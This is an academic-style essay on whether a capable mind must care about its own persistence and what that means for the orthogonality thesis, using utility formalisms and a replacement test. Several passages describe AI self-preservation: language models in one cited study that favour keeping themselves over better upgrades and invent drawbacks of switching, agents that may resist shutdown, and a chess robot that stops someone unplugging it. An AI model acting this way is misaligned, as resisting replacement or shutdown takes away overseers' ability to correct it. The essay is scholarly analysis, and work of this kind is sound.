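# Self-Concern as an Added Goal: Can a Mind Care About Its Own Persistence and Still Have Any Final Goal?

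## The claim that relevance depends on concern

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable mind might want something that people would find pointless. Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a mind can find its way in an open-ended world only if it has something at stake, and that what is ultimately at stake is its own continued existence. This view seems to conflict with the thesis because it seems to limit what a capable mind can want. One answer, the added-goal reply, is that a mind could care about its own survival and also have almost any other final goal.

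### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal, as a person might want a train ticket only in order to visit a friend. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately did not require the goals to be reasonable, so an agent with an absurd goal still counts as highly intelligent if it is good at getting what it wants.

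His examples were an artificial agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates decimals of pi forever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, $U(w)$ is the number of paperclips in outcome $w$. The agent estimates how many paperclips each available policy would produce and follows the policy with the highest estimate it can find. Suppose two outcomes each contain a trillion paperclips, but the maximiser survives in one and has melted itself down for wire in the other. Both get the same number, because the maximiser's persistence doesn't appear in $U$.

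An agent with no final concern for its own survival would still usually try to survive. Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any goal about the future has an instrumental reason to be around to work on it. He added that for software that can copy itself, even this reason may not extend to any particular body or copy. But he took final concern for survival to be optional. People seem to have it, while some artificial agents may place "no final value whatever on their own survival". An opponent who ties intelligence to self-concern has to deny that last claim.

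Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. To count as having a goal, an agent may need to connect it to the way it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. And an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also pointed out that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent some particular goal.

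Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that has it. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is impossible, so that goal doesn't qualify. The strong form adds that such an agent is no harder to build than the goal itself requires, and that it need not be twisted or inefficient. Both forms concern what some possible agent could be like, so a particular design that can't take on a certain goal is not a counterexample to either.

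The article supports the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food and eat it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions about how many paperclips each policy would produce, so it should be able to answer them about as well.

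The people who work for the aliens already care about many things, including staying alive, and they bring to the job whatever lets them tell useful facts from useless ones. Their success would show that paperclips are a tractable goal for minds like theirs, but someone could accept that and still doubt that a mind that cared only about paperclips would do as well. The relevance problem gives this doubt some substance.

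### The relevance problem

An agent pursuing a goal in the real world has to work out which facts are relevant to that goal. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has stored the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't infer that the bomb will come out with the battery, and the bomb goes off.

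Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So the designers build R2D1, which tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

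R2D1 fails because it has to retrieve and examine a fact before it can label it irrelevant, and by then it has used the time the label was meant to save. It also never finishes, because there are endlessly many things that pulling a wagon will not do. Dennett quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on the same problem in formal logic, where adding an axiom permits more conclusions and removes none. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add new ones stating that those theorems are irrelevant. Dennett concluded that an agent needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and it has to choose what to use without going through everything first.

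Better information wouldn't help either. Dennett imagined giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of the probabilities. It would believe that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Only the belief about the bomb matters, and the robot still has to pick out that belief before the bomb goes off.

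Philosophers call this the frame problem, although John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower difficulty about representing change in logic. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defined the broad version as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context. Jerry Fodor's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes, is the question of how a robot's program determines which of its beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun a course of action.

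An obvious approach is to use shortcuts. Some of the programs Dennett discussed relied on stereotyped scenes or scripts, which directed attention to a few features by default. They worked well while the world matched the stereotype but recovered badly when it didn't.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that every such fix depends on an earlier judgement about what is relevant. A rule of thumb works only in some situations, so the agent must first recognise what kind of situation it is in, which already requires judging which features matter. If we instead treat finding the relevant facts as an optimisation problem, we need a space of options to search. Setting the limits of that space well is a new optimisation problem with its own search space, and so on without end. A general definition of relevance can't stop this regress, because there is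 no property that all relevant things share.

The paper explains this by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has fixed the options and rules in advance, so the problem doesn't come up. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody has fixed them.

Only limited minds have this problem. According to Arbital, the orthogonality thesis visibly holds for certain formally specified agents, which can optimise any utility function. But these agents are larger than their environments and use enormous computing power, so they can presumably consider everything. Arbital also says there is no known reason to expect efficient versions of such agents for some goals but not others. If relevance depends on self-concern, that might be such a reason, since it would count against goals that leave out the agent itself.

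### How organisms come to have something at stake

Even very simple organisms can pick out what matters. A bacterium swims toward nutrients and away from toxins without getting stuck working out irrelevant facts. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this ability to the way organisms keep themselves in existence.

The claim rests on the idea that a feature of a situation is relevant to an agent when it helps or hinders the agent's goals. A being for which nothing is good or bad would therefore have no basis for telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Bostrom could agree with this, because a paperclip maximiser has a goal, and steel wire is relevant to it.

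The disagreement starts with their next claim, that the goals must be the agent's own. A programmer gives an algorithm its objective, and with it a fixed way of categorizing the world. The algorithm can search within that frame, but on their view it can't work out for itself what is relevant in a new kind of situation. They think only an agent with its own goals can do this, so they need to explain where such goals could come from without presupposing a mind that sets them.

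Jaeger and colleagues answer with autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes drive the reactions that build its large molecules, including more enzymes. Its membrane controls what goes in and out, which helps maintain the internal conditions the reactions need, and the reactions supply material for the membrane. None of these parts would last without the others. A candle flame also maintains a pattern for a while by using up fuel, but it doesn't make the things it depends on. Because a cell's activity produces the cell itself, they say that every organism's primary goal is to keep producing itself. The cell doesn't have to represent this goal or be aware of it.

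A cell also has to keep drawing energy from its surroundings and working to repair and replace its parts, or it dies. Precariousness is the condition of a system whose processes stop unless it keeps acting to sustain them. Jaeger and colleagues base a minimal standard of right and wrong for the organism on this condition, since the right thing to do is, at the least, whatever keeps it alive. They also use it to explain motivation. On their view, a system that can't perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, "has no reason to act", which is why somebody has to start a computer program before it does anything.

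Once an organism has a standard and a motive, some parts of the world matter to it and most don't. Sugar sustains a bacterium and toxins threaten it, and bacteria have evolved automatic responses that distinguish the two. The bacterium never considers irrelevant facts, so it doesn't need to discard them. In more complicated organisms, the goals, possible actions and opportunities in the environment keep changing one another, but the authors think animal and human cognition elaborate the same basic ability.

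The claim that relevance depends on concern seems plausible for bacteria. Extending it to every possible capable mind requires the further claim that no other source of goals would do, and the support for that is thinner. Much of it is the claim that what can't perish has no reason to act, for which Jaeger and colleagues rely on earlier writers such as the philosopher Hans Jonas. A defender of the paperclip maximiser will say that wanting paperclips is a reason to act. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a goal from a designer only imitates real motivation, but then they would need to explain why an imitation couldn't guide action just as well.

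Dennett's story complicates this claim slightly, because R1's only task was to fend for itself, and it still pulled the bomb out along with the battery. So an instruction to survive doesn't solve the relevance problem. If self-concern helps at all, the kind matters, and Jaeger and colleagues clearly mean something in the organisation of the system rather than an added goal.

The same paper also makes the much stronger claim that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to find what is relevant. If this is true, no purely algorithmic system will ever have general competence, whatever its goals, and there is no point in worrying about which final goals such a system could have. One can reject this claim and still accept that relevance depends on a stake in one's own survival, because that idea doesn't rule out a machine that runs on algorithms and whose survival is precarious in the right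 way.

Jaeger and colleagues also treat survival as the primary goal but not the only one. They write that different and even conflicting goals can coexist in very simple agents, such as a bacterium that meets a nutrient gradient and a toxin in the same place and is attracted and repelled at once. Though suggestive, the example doesn't yet show a goal that has nothing to do with survival, because feeding and avoiding poison both serve survival.

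### The challenge and the added-goal reply

Jaeger and colleagues direct their argument at computational theories of mind, and the orthogonality thesis is not their target. But one can build an argument against the thesis out of what they say:

1. A mind that is competent in an open-ended world must be able to pick out what is relevant.
2. A mind can pick out what is relevant only if it has concerns.
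3. Concern is at bottom concern for one's own persistence.
4. So every mind that is competent in an open-ended world has some concern for its own persistence.
5. So no such mind has a final goal to which its own persistence is indifferent.

A goal is indifferent to an agent's persistence, in the sense of line 5, if it ranks outcomes the same way whether or not the agent survives in them. Making paperclips, counting sand and calculating pi are all goals of this kind. If line 5 is true, none of the agents in Bostrom's examples could be a capable mind in an open-ended world, and even the weak form of the thesis is doubtful for minds of limited size.

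Someone who gives the added-goal reply accepts all three premises, including the controversial premise 3, and therefore accepts line 4. They reject the inference from 4 to 5. Line 4 is the claim that every capable mind has at least one concern of a certain kind, while line 5 is a claim about all of the mind's final goals. Similarly, everyone who survives an arctic winter outdoors owns a coat, but it doesn't follow that they own only coats.

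The reply is that even if a capable mind must have some concern for its own persistence, it can also have a final goal that is otherwise arbitrary, such as making paperclips.

If its premises are true, the challenge rules out a capable mind that cares about an arbitrary final goal but not at all about its own persistence. It leaves open a mind that cares about both, at least until someone says more about what adding self-concern to the final goal involves and whether the two are compatible.

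The reply depends on what "at bottom" means in premise 3. It could mean that a mind can't have any concerns unless it is also concerned for its own persistence, or that every concern is really a concern for persistence. On the second reading, line 5 follows from premise 3 almost immediately, since a wish for paperclips would just be an odd form of the wish to go on existing. The reply can therefore grant premise 3 only on the first reading. This seems to be a fair reading of Jaeger and colleagues, who write that motivation "ultimately stems from our fragility and mortality". That is a claim about where motivation comes from, and a motive can come from the need to stay alive without being about staying alive, as with parents who would die for their children.

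Accepting this reply means conceding that the strong form of the thesis isn't quite right if a capable paperclip maximiser needs a concern for itself that the goal of making paperclips doesn't call for. This concession would be unnecessary if instrumental self-concern turned out to be enough. Bostrom's own wording is easier to keep, because he wrote "more or less any final goal" and already allowed for some constraints. A requirement of self-concern could perhaps be another.

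The reply is also conditional. Someone who gives it says only what would follow for final goals if relevance depended on concern, and concern depended on having one's own existence at stake, without asserting either claim. A person who thinks that today's language models already pick out what matters, with nothing at stake for themselves, will reject premise 2 or premise 3 and does not need the reply.

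## What it means to add self-concern to an arbitrary goal

On the added-goal reply, every capable mind has some concern for its own persistence, and its other goals are left open. This may still be a limit on final goals, though it sounds more permissive, because it rules out any capable mind without self-concern. Whether it is one depends on what "adding" a goal means.

### A weighted sum of two goals

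Let $S(w)$ be 1 if the agent persists in outcome $w$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $G(w)$ measure how well the outcome serves the arbitrary goal, for instance by counting paperclips. There are several ways to combine two goals, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

$$U = \lambda S + (1-\lambda)G, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the agent is a pure paperclip maximiser. At $\lambda = 1$, $G$ has no weight and the agent cares only about persisting. In between, it seems to care about both.

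One might expect any $\lambda$ above zero to rule out the pure maximiser. It doesn't, if $G$ can be any function at all. Take any utility function $U$, with or without concern for survival, and any $\lambda$ below 1, and set

$$G = \frac{U - \lambda S}{1-\lambda}.$$

With this $G$, the weighted sum is $\lambda S + (U - \lambda S)$, which equals $U$. So every utility function fits the formula as a mixture of survival and some other goal.

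For example, let $P$ be the number of paperclips and let $\lambda$ be one half. If $G = 2P - S$, the weighted sum is $\frac{1}{2}S + \frac{1}{2}(2P - S) = P$. The agent gives half its weight to surviving, but its other goal includes an equally strong aversion to surviving, and the two cancel. It would melt itself down for one more paperclip, just as a pure paperclip maximiser would. If $G = 2P - 3S$, the sum is $P - S$, and the agent would rather not exist. Adding a term for survival therefore does not guarantee self-concern.

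The same thing can happen by accident in agents that learn from rewards. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines an agent with a final goal of continuing as one that maximises its expected time alive, $\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$, where $\gamma$ makes later moments count for less. Now take an agent that maximises its total reward and collects reward only while it is alive. If a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward $r_t$, its total becomes

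$$\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t + c)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t] = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t] + c\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t].$$

The last term is Altman's survival goal with weight $c$. Raising all the rewards adds a survival goal and lowering them takes one away.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves two results about an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and gets zero reward forever once it is dead. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided some alternative has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting every reward by the same amount ordinarily doesn't change behaviour, but here it can, because the reward for being dead stays at zero. Martin and colleagues warn that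 agents people can actually build may behave differently. But these results show that someone could give an agent a survival bonus and unknowingly cancel it by choosing a different zero point for the task reward.

### Three ways to prefer persisting

To prevent cancellation, we can require $G$ to depend only on the rest of the world, meaning everything except whether this agent persists. This requirement barely weakens the reply, since paperclips, grains of sand and digits of pi are all in the rest of the world. With $G$ limited this way, "the agent also cares about persisting" could mean at least three things.

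The agent might prefer to persist when two outcomes serve $G$ equally well. If both contain the same number of paperclips and it survives in only one, it chooses that one. Requiring this tie-breaking preference excludes the pure maximiser, which is indifferent between the two. It also excludes agents whose final goals include their own end, such as one that wants to make a million paperclips and also wants, for its own sake, to stop existing afterwards. The preference is compatible with every possible ranking of the rest of the world, and a paperclip maximiser with it would still give up its existence for a single extra paperclip.

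A stronger preference has a price: the agent will give up some $G$ in order to persist. Dividing the weighted sum by $1-\lambda$ doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, and it gives

$$U = G + kS, \qquad k = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

so that $k$ is the value of persistence in paperclips. Any $k$ above zero excludes the same agents as the tie-breaking preference, and also those that put $G$ absolutely first. It leaves any goal about the rest of the world, including goals for which the agent would die if the gain were large enough. Having a price can look like breaking ties when outcomes are certain. An agent with $k = 1/2$ would never give up a whole paperclip to survive, but it would give up a one-in-three chance of a paperclip, and a mere tie-breaker wouldn't.

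The strongest preference puts persistence first, so that no number of paperclips would make up for the agent ceasing to exist. This excludes every goal the agent would die for. It is too strong as a general account of minds that care about themselves, because a parent who would die for a child doesn't meet it. An agent with this preference can still have any ranking of the outcomes in which it survives, although it may give little attention to a goal that always comes second.

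A person in terrible pain may want to live and also, on balance, want to die. Such a person surely has self-concern, but doesn't satisfy any of the three conditions, even the tie-breaking one, because a utility function assigns each outcome a single net value. Utility functions are good for describing what a mind would choose, but they don't settle how it comes to choose it, so they can't be used to distinguish an outweighed concern from an absent one. If relevance requires a working concern for oneself that other motives may outweigh, then the three conditions exclude too much, and even the agent with $G = 2P - S$ might qualify if it had real drives behind both terms.

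### Measuring self-concern

A definition of the absence of self-concern makes it possible to measure how much of it there is. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a preprint from June of that year, argues that advanced AI would be safer if it placed no value on its own continuation. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, and let $G$ measure how well a state achieves its final goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

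$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s').$$

In other words, running matters to the agent exactly as much as it matters to the goal.

Such an agent may still want to keep running. Mao describes a system whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge, and whose reasons for staying on are all instrumental. It supports handing over to a more capable successor but may resist a shutdown that would set the goal back.

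If $s$ is the state in which the agent is running, the difference between the two sides gives a measure of final self-concern:

$$D = [U(s) - U(s')] - [G(s) - G(s')].$$

$D$ is zero for an indifferent agent, positive for one with a final preference for persisting, and negative for one with a final preference for ceasing to exist. Instrumental self-concern doesn't affect $D$ because it appears in both brackets.

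This works only if $U$ and $G$ use the same scale. Suppose $\lambda$ is one half and the agent's continued running would add 100 paperclips. In the original weighted sum, the first bracket is 50.5 and the second is 100, so $D$ is $-49.5$, which wrongly suggests that the agent wants to die. This happens because the weighted sum halves the value of each paperclip. Dividing the weighted sum by $1-\lambda$ corrects this, making the first bracket 101 and $D$ equal to 1. For any mixed agent on this common scale, $D$ equals $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is $k$.

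For the same reason, $\lambda$ alone is a poor measure of how much an agent cares about itself. An agent that values its persistence at 50 paperclips has a $\lambda$ of about 0.98 if $G$ is measured in single paperclips and about 0.05 if $G$ is measured in thousands, but it makes the same choices either way.

Mao's definition also works only if $G$ is specified independently of $U$. If $G$ meant everything the agent values, $U$ and $G$ would be the same function, $D$ would always be zero, and even an agent that cared only about staying alive would count as indifferent to its own existence.

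### The replacement test

Suppose an agent will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running. Someone offers to replace it with a successor that will make 1,010, but the agent will cease to exist if it accepts. The agent is certain about both numbers, and nothing else depends on the choice.

A pure maximiser accepts, because 1,010 is more than 1,000. An agent that values its persistence at 50 paperclips refuses, because 1,010 is less than 1,050. It would accept only if the successor would make more than 1,050. An agent's $D$ is the number of paperclips at which it changes its mind, minus 1,000.

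| Agent | When it accepts the successor |
|---|---|
| Would pay 50 paperclips to stop existing | The successor makes more than 950 |
| Pure maximiser | The successor makes more than 1,000; it doesn't mind either way at exactly 1,000 |
| Persists only to break ties | The successor makes more than 1,000; it refuses at exactly 1,000 |
| Values persistence at 50 paperclips | The successor makes more than 1,050 |
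| Puts persistence first | Never |

Certainty is important to the set-up. If a pure maximiser thought there was a 5% chance that the successor would make nothing, it would expect 959.5 paperclips from accepting and would refuse. An agent might also overrate its own usefulness without placing any final value on itself, so Mao requires an indifferent agent to judge its own continuation by the same standards of evidence as anything else.

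The test also assumes that replacement ends the agent. Bostrom suggested that for software that can easily change bodies and copy itself, keeping the same goal might be a key part of survival. If persisting only means that something with the same goal carries on, the agent would survive through a successor that also wants paperclips, so it could accept the offer even if it put persistence first.

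Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 23 language models in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. Each model considered 1,000 possible software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement's benchmark scores were higher on average, by up to five percentage points. The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system when playing that role but favoured the upgrade when playing the replacement. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

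The reversals became rarer as the replacement's advantage grew, which fits an agent that gives persistence limited weight rather than one that puts it first. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also made reversals less common, as one would expect if it matters what counts as persisting. But the prompt told each model which system it was, and a model that argues for its assigned side would produce the same reversals. The models also tended to invent drawbacks of switching when they played the old system and to dismiss them when they played the new one, so some of the bias may lie in their factual claims rather than their values. The study is therefore weak evidence that any of them has final self-concern.

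Final and instrumental self-concern can be hard to tell apart without a choice designed to separate them. Altman points out that both kinds of agent may avoid shutdown in the same way. To distinguish them, Altman computed an entropy from a statistical model of their movements on a small grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. As the weight on continuing rose from 0 to 1 in eleven steps, average entropy rose from about 0.60 to 0.84, with a correlation of 0.93. But the standard deviation at each step was between 0.25 and 0.43, so individual runs overlapped a great deal. The method also failed when Altman applied it to a one-dimensional corridor without retraining. So far, it has detected only a weight that the experimenter chose, in the environment where the detector was trained.

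### How much self-concern relevance needs

The cost of the added-goal reply depends on the size of the self-concern. Suppose $S$ and $G$ both run from 0 to 1. Then

$$U - G = \lambda(S - G),$$

which is never larger than $\lambda$ in either direction. By making $\lambda$ small enough, we can bring the mixed agent as close as we like to one that cares only about $G$. An agent that values its persistence at a thousandth of a paperclip will turn down a successor only if the expected improvement is a thousandth of a paperclip or less. If relevance requires some self-concern but any amount will do, the reply gives up almost nothing.

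If relevance requires a minimum amount of self-concern, it matters whether that minimum is fixed or proportional to what the agent could achieve. A fixed minimum of 50 paperclips would be trivial to an agent that could make a trillion. But if the agent had to value its persistence at a tenth of everything it could achieve, it would refuse any successor that would make fewer than 100 billion extra paperclips, and it would serve its other goal much less faithfully.

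Jaeger and colleagues don't specify an amount. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which rejects the orthogonality thesis, argues that evolved intelligence is thoroughly value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This gives some reason to think the amount might be large, since concern for survival would then affect what a mind notices and remembers long before it compares any outcomes. But a need can have a large influence on learning and a small one on later choices. A fisherman who learned to read the weather because his life depended on it may use the skill in retirement to win bets. The paper's argument is also about minds that evolved, and extending it to every possible mind would take a further argument.

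Someone who thinks relevance depends on concern might object that a concern worth a thousandth of a paperclip would rarely affect a decision, so it could hardly be what makes the world matter to an agent. This seems to me the most serious problem for the small-$\lambda$ version of the reply. The self-concern has to be strong enough to make the world matter to the agent but weak enough not to interfere with $G$. These requirements conflict if a concern's ability to pick out what is relevant depends on its weight in the agent's choices, and we can't tell from the formula whether it does.

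### Whether a required component is a restriction

A critic can correctly say that a compulsory component is a restriction by definition. Once $G$ can't cancel $S$, requiring self-concern rules out every utility function without it, including that of Bostrom's agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. The defender can again answer that "more or less any" allows exceptions.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects to this kind of answer. It argues that the limits Bostrom already accepted, such as those on memory and on goals that undermine themselves, exclude indefinitely large regions of possible goals and so defeat the thesis. It notes that Bostrom called these limits "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but kept "more or less any". The objection applies equally to requiring self-concern, which excludes infinitely many goals because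 every ranking of the rest of the world has a version without self-concern.

But it also leaves infinitely many goals, and counting isn't a good way to compare those removed with those left. Removing the odd numbers removes infinitely many whole numbers, yet every odd number is next to an even one. Similarly, every goal that is indifferent to the agent's survival has close neighbours that rank the rest of the world the same way and add a tiny $k$. If a tiny $k$ is enough, "more or less any" seems a fair description of what remains.

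The description is less fair in two cases. An agent that would give up 50 paperclips to stop existing has no close neighbour among the permitted agents, because they all want to persist at least slightly. If relevance required a mind to put persistence first, even the pure maximiser would have no close neighbour, since every permitted agent would refuse to die for a trillion paperclips. The essay accepts a more modest version of the thesis, that final goals can vary much more than our experience of people and animals suggests. Minds that cared about themselves and also about paperclips, sand or pi would be enough to make that version true.

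### The weak and strong forms

The weak form, that every tractable goal has some possible agent, doesn't specify whether the agent may have other final goals. If it may, the weak form still holds for goals about the rest of the world, because an agent that also cares about its own persistence can value paperclips for their own sake. If the goal has to be everything the agent cares about, the weak form is false for capable minds of limited size, assuming that relevance does require final self-concern. Arbital allows exceptions only for goals that dictate how an agent thinks, such as making paperclips for a final reason other than valuing them, so a goal that is just about the number of paperclips doesn't qualify.

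Even on the stricter reading, the weak form could still be true of idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which have no relevance problem. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, claiming that superintelligent agents with "essentially arbitrary goals" can exist, both as idealised agents and as physically possible ones. The challenge applies only to the claim about physically possible agents. If the self-concern they need is small, their goals would still be essentially arbitrary, and the weak form would remain largely true. This result also differs greatly from the opposing view, which Arbital mentions, that any AI would end up pursuing only its own survival.

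On the strong form, an agent is no harder to build than its goal requires. Self-concern is a bigger problem for this form, because the designer of a paperclip maker would have to build it in as well, even if $k$ is tiny. Restricting the strong form to goals that already include self-concern might save it, but a reader of Arbital's article noted that the thesis is a tautology if the possible goals are just whatever goals powerful agents can have.

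Another comment there suggests a looser standard, on which the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. A paperclip maker with a little self-concern might meet this standard, depending on how much machinery and effort the self-concern takes, which could be a lot even if $k$ is small. A line of code that adds a thousandth of a paperclip to the agent's score for surviving takes almost none, but a body that has to keep rebuilding itself could take a great deal.

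## Which kind of self-concern the argument requires

A machine might get self-concern from a line of code that rewards survival or from a body that has to keep rebuilding itself, but the two have little else in common. So far $S$ has been a term in a utility function, because such terms are easy to write down. Jaeger and colleagues had in mind something closer to the self-concern that comes from having such a body.

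Instrumental and final self-concern both depend on an agent valuing its own persistence, either as a means or for its own sake. Constitutive self-concern consists in how a system organises and sustains itself, and it needn't be among the system's goals. For the added-goal reply to work, the self-concern it adds must be of the kind that could make facts relevant to an agent, and that kind must be compatible with an arbitrary $G$.

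### Survival as a means to other goals

If instrumental self-concern were enough, nobody would need to add self-concern as a goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design will protect themselves unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot that nobody has told to survive. The robot can't play chess once it is destroyed, so outcomes in which it is destroyed get a very low score, and it will work to avoid them.

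Bostrom treated the usefulness of survival as one case of what he called instrumental convergence, the tendency of some means to be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. We can write the instrumental value of survival as

$$I = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{the agent persists}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{the agent ceases}],$$

the amount of $G$ the agent expects if it goes on existing minus the amount it expects if it doesn't. If $I$ were positive for every capable agent, and if that were all the self-concern relevance required, the challenge to the orthogonality thesis would vanish. A pure paperclip maximiser would already care about itself in the required way, because wanting paperclips would bring the concern along.

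Some philosophers doubt that survival is useful for so many goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would be more likely to make. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no separate bias towards self-preservation.

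A bias towards keeping options open can still favour survival. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, staying on lets the agent choose later among nine others, and the values of all ten are independent draws from the same distribution. In nine cases out of ten, the agent can then get the best outcome only by staying on. But if staying on means sitting in a locked storeroom, it too leads to only one outcome, and the odds fall to one in two. In this example, survival matters only when it preserves options.

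Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that survival promotes an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline. The baseline matters because if a thousand other machines would make the same paperclips anyway, one machine's survival hardly makes them more likely. Another account explains promotion by how well an action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions that people draw from instrumental convergence.

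Gallow and Sharadin mainly ask whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and a tendency with many exceptions could still be dangerous. Exceptions are a bigger problem for the argument here. In the replacement test, the successor would make ten more paperclips than a pure maximiser, so the maximiser's $I$ is $-10$. If relevance depended on instrumental self-concern, the maximiser would become unable to tell what was relevant as soon as it learned about the successor, and might then be unable to work out how to hand over the factory. It is hard to believe that an offer of a better replacement would have this effect.

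Instrumental self-concern also seems unable to explain relevance, because it depends on a prior judgement of relevance. Before the chess robot can conclude that it should stop a man reaching for the plug, it has to notice, among all the facts about the room, that he affects its future games. Noticing this is the relevance problem again. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, restates the regress in which setting up a search for what is relevant already takes a judgement of relevance. He doesn't apply the regress to survival, but it applies there too, because an agent that values survival because it has worked out that survival helps $G$ must already be able to tell what helps $G$.

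A designer could work this out in advance and give the robot a standing disposition to protect itself. That would avoid the circle, but the robot would have a stored goal of surviving, whatever the designer's reasons for storing it. Alternatively, the agent might start with a rough sense of what serves $G$, acquire a rough concern for itself, and use each to improve the other. There is nothing wrong with such a loop once it is running. But if $G$ can supply the first bit of relevance, then a goal unrelated to survival can make facts relevant, and premise 3 of the challenge, that concern is fundamentally concern for one's own persistence, is false. So instrumental self-concern can't help anyone who accepts that premise, and anyone who rejects it doesn't need the added-goal reply.

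### Survival as a goal that a designer writes in

Final self-concern avoids this circle, because an agent with the utility function $G + kS$ doesn't have to work out that survival is useful. It is also easy to add, and experimenters have already trained simulated agents with rewards for staying alive. Critics doubt that a term like $kS$ would make survival matter to the agent.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, give the most detailed version of this criticism. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which traces the mind to the activity by which living things maintain themselves. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted a warm room, but the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. In their view, more elaborate machinery doesn't change this. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs, standing for hunger and thirst, which have a function because they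 affect how it moves. But Froese and Ziemke think such inputs only complicate the route from the robot's sensors to its motors, and that "thirst" is a label for the benefit of observers.

Froese and Ziemke also draw on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that facts and rules have no significance by themselves, and that a predicate marking which of them are relevant is just another fact without significance. Dennett's robot R2D1 had a practical version of this problem with its list of things to ignore. Froese and Ziemke extend Dreyfus's point to numerical signals, including the reward-like signals of a designed "value system".

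One of their examples is a robot that has to keep moving around on a table without falling off. Other researchers had proposed counting such a robot as cognitive for as long as it met these conditions. Froese and Ziemke imagine the experimenters adding a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. Under the proposal, the robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing matters only to the experimenters. The experimenters also imposed the rule against falling off, so on this view a survival term is as much an outside imposition as the rule about the middle of the table, even though it seems to concern the robot itself.

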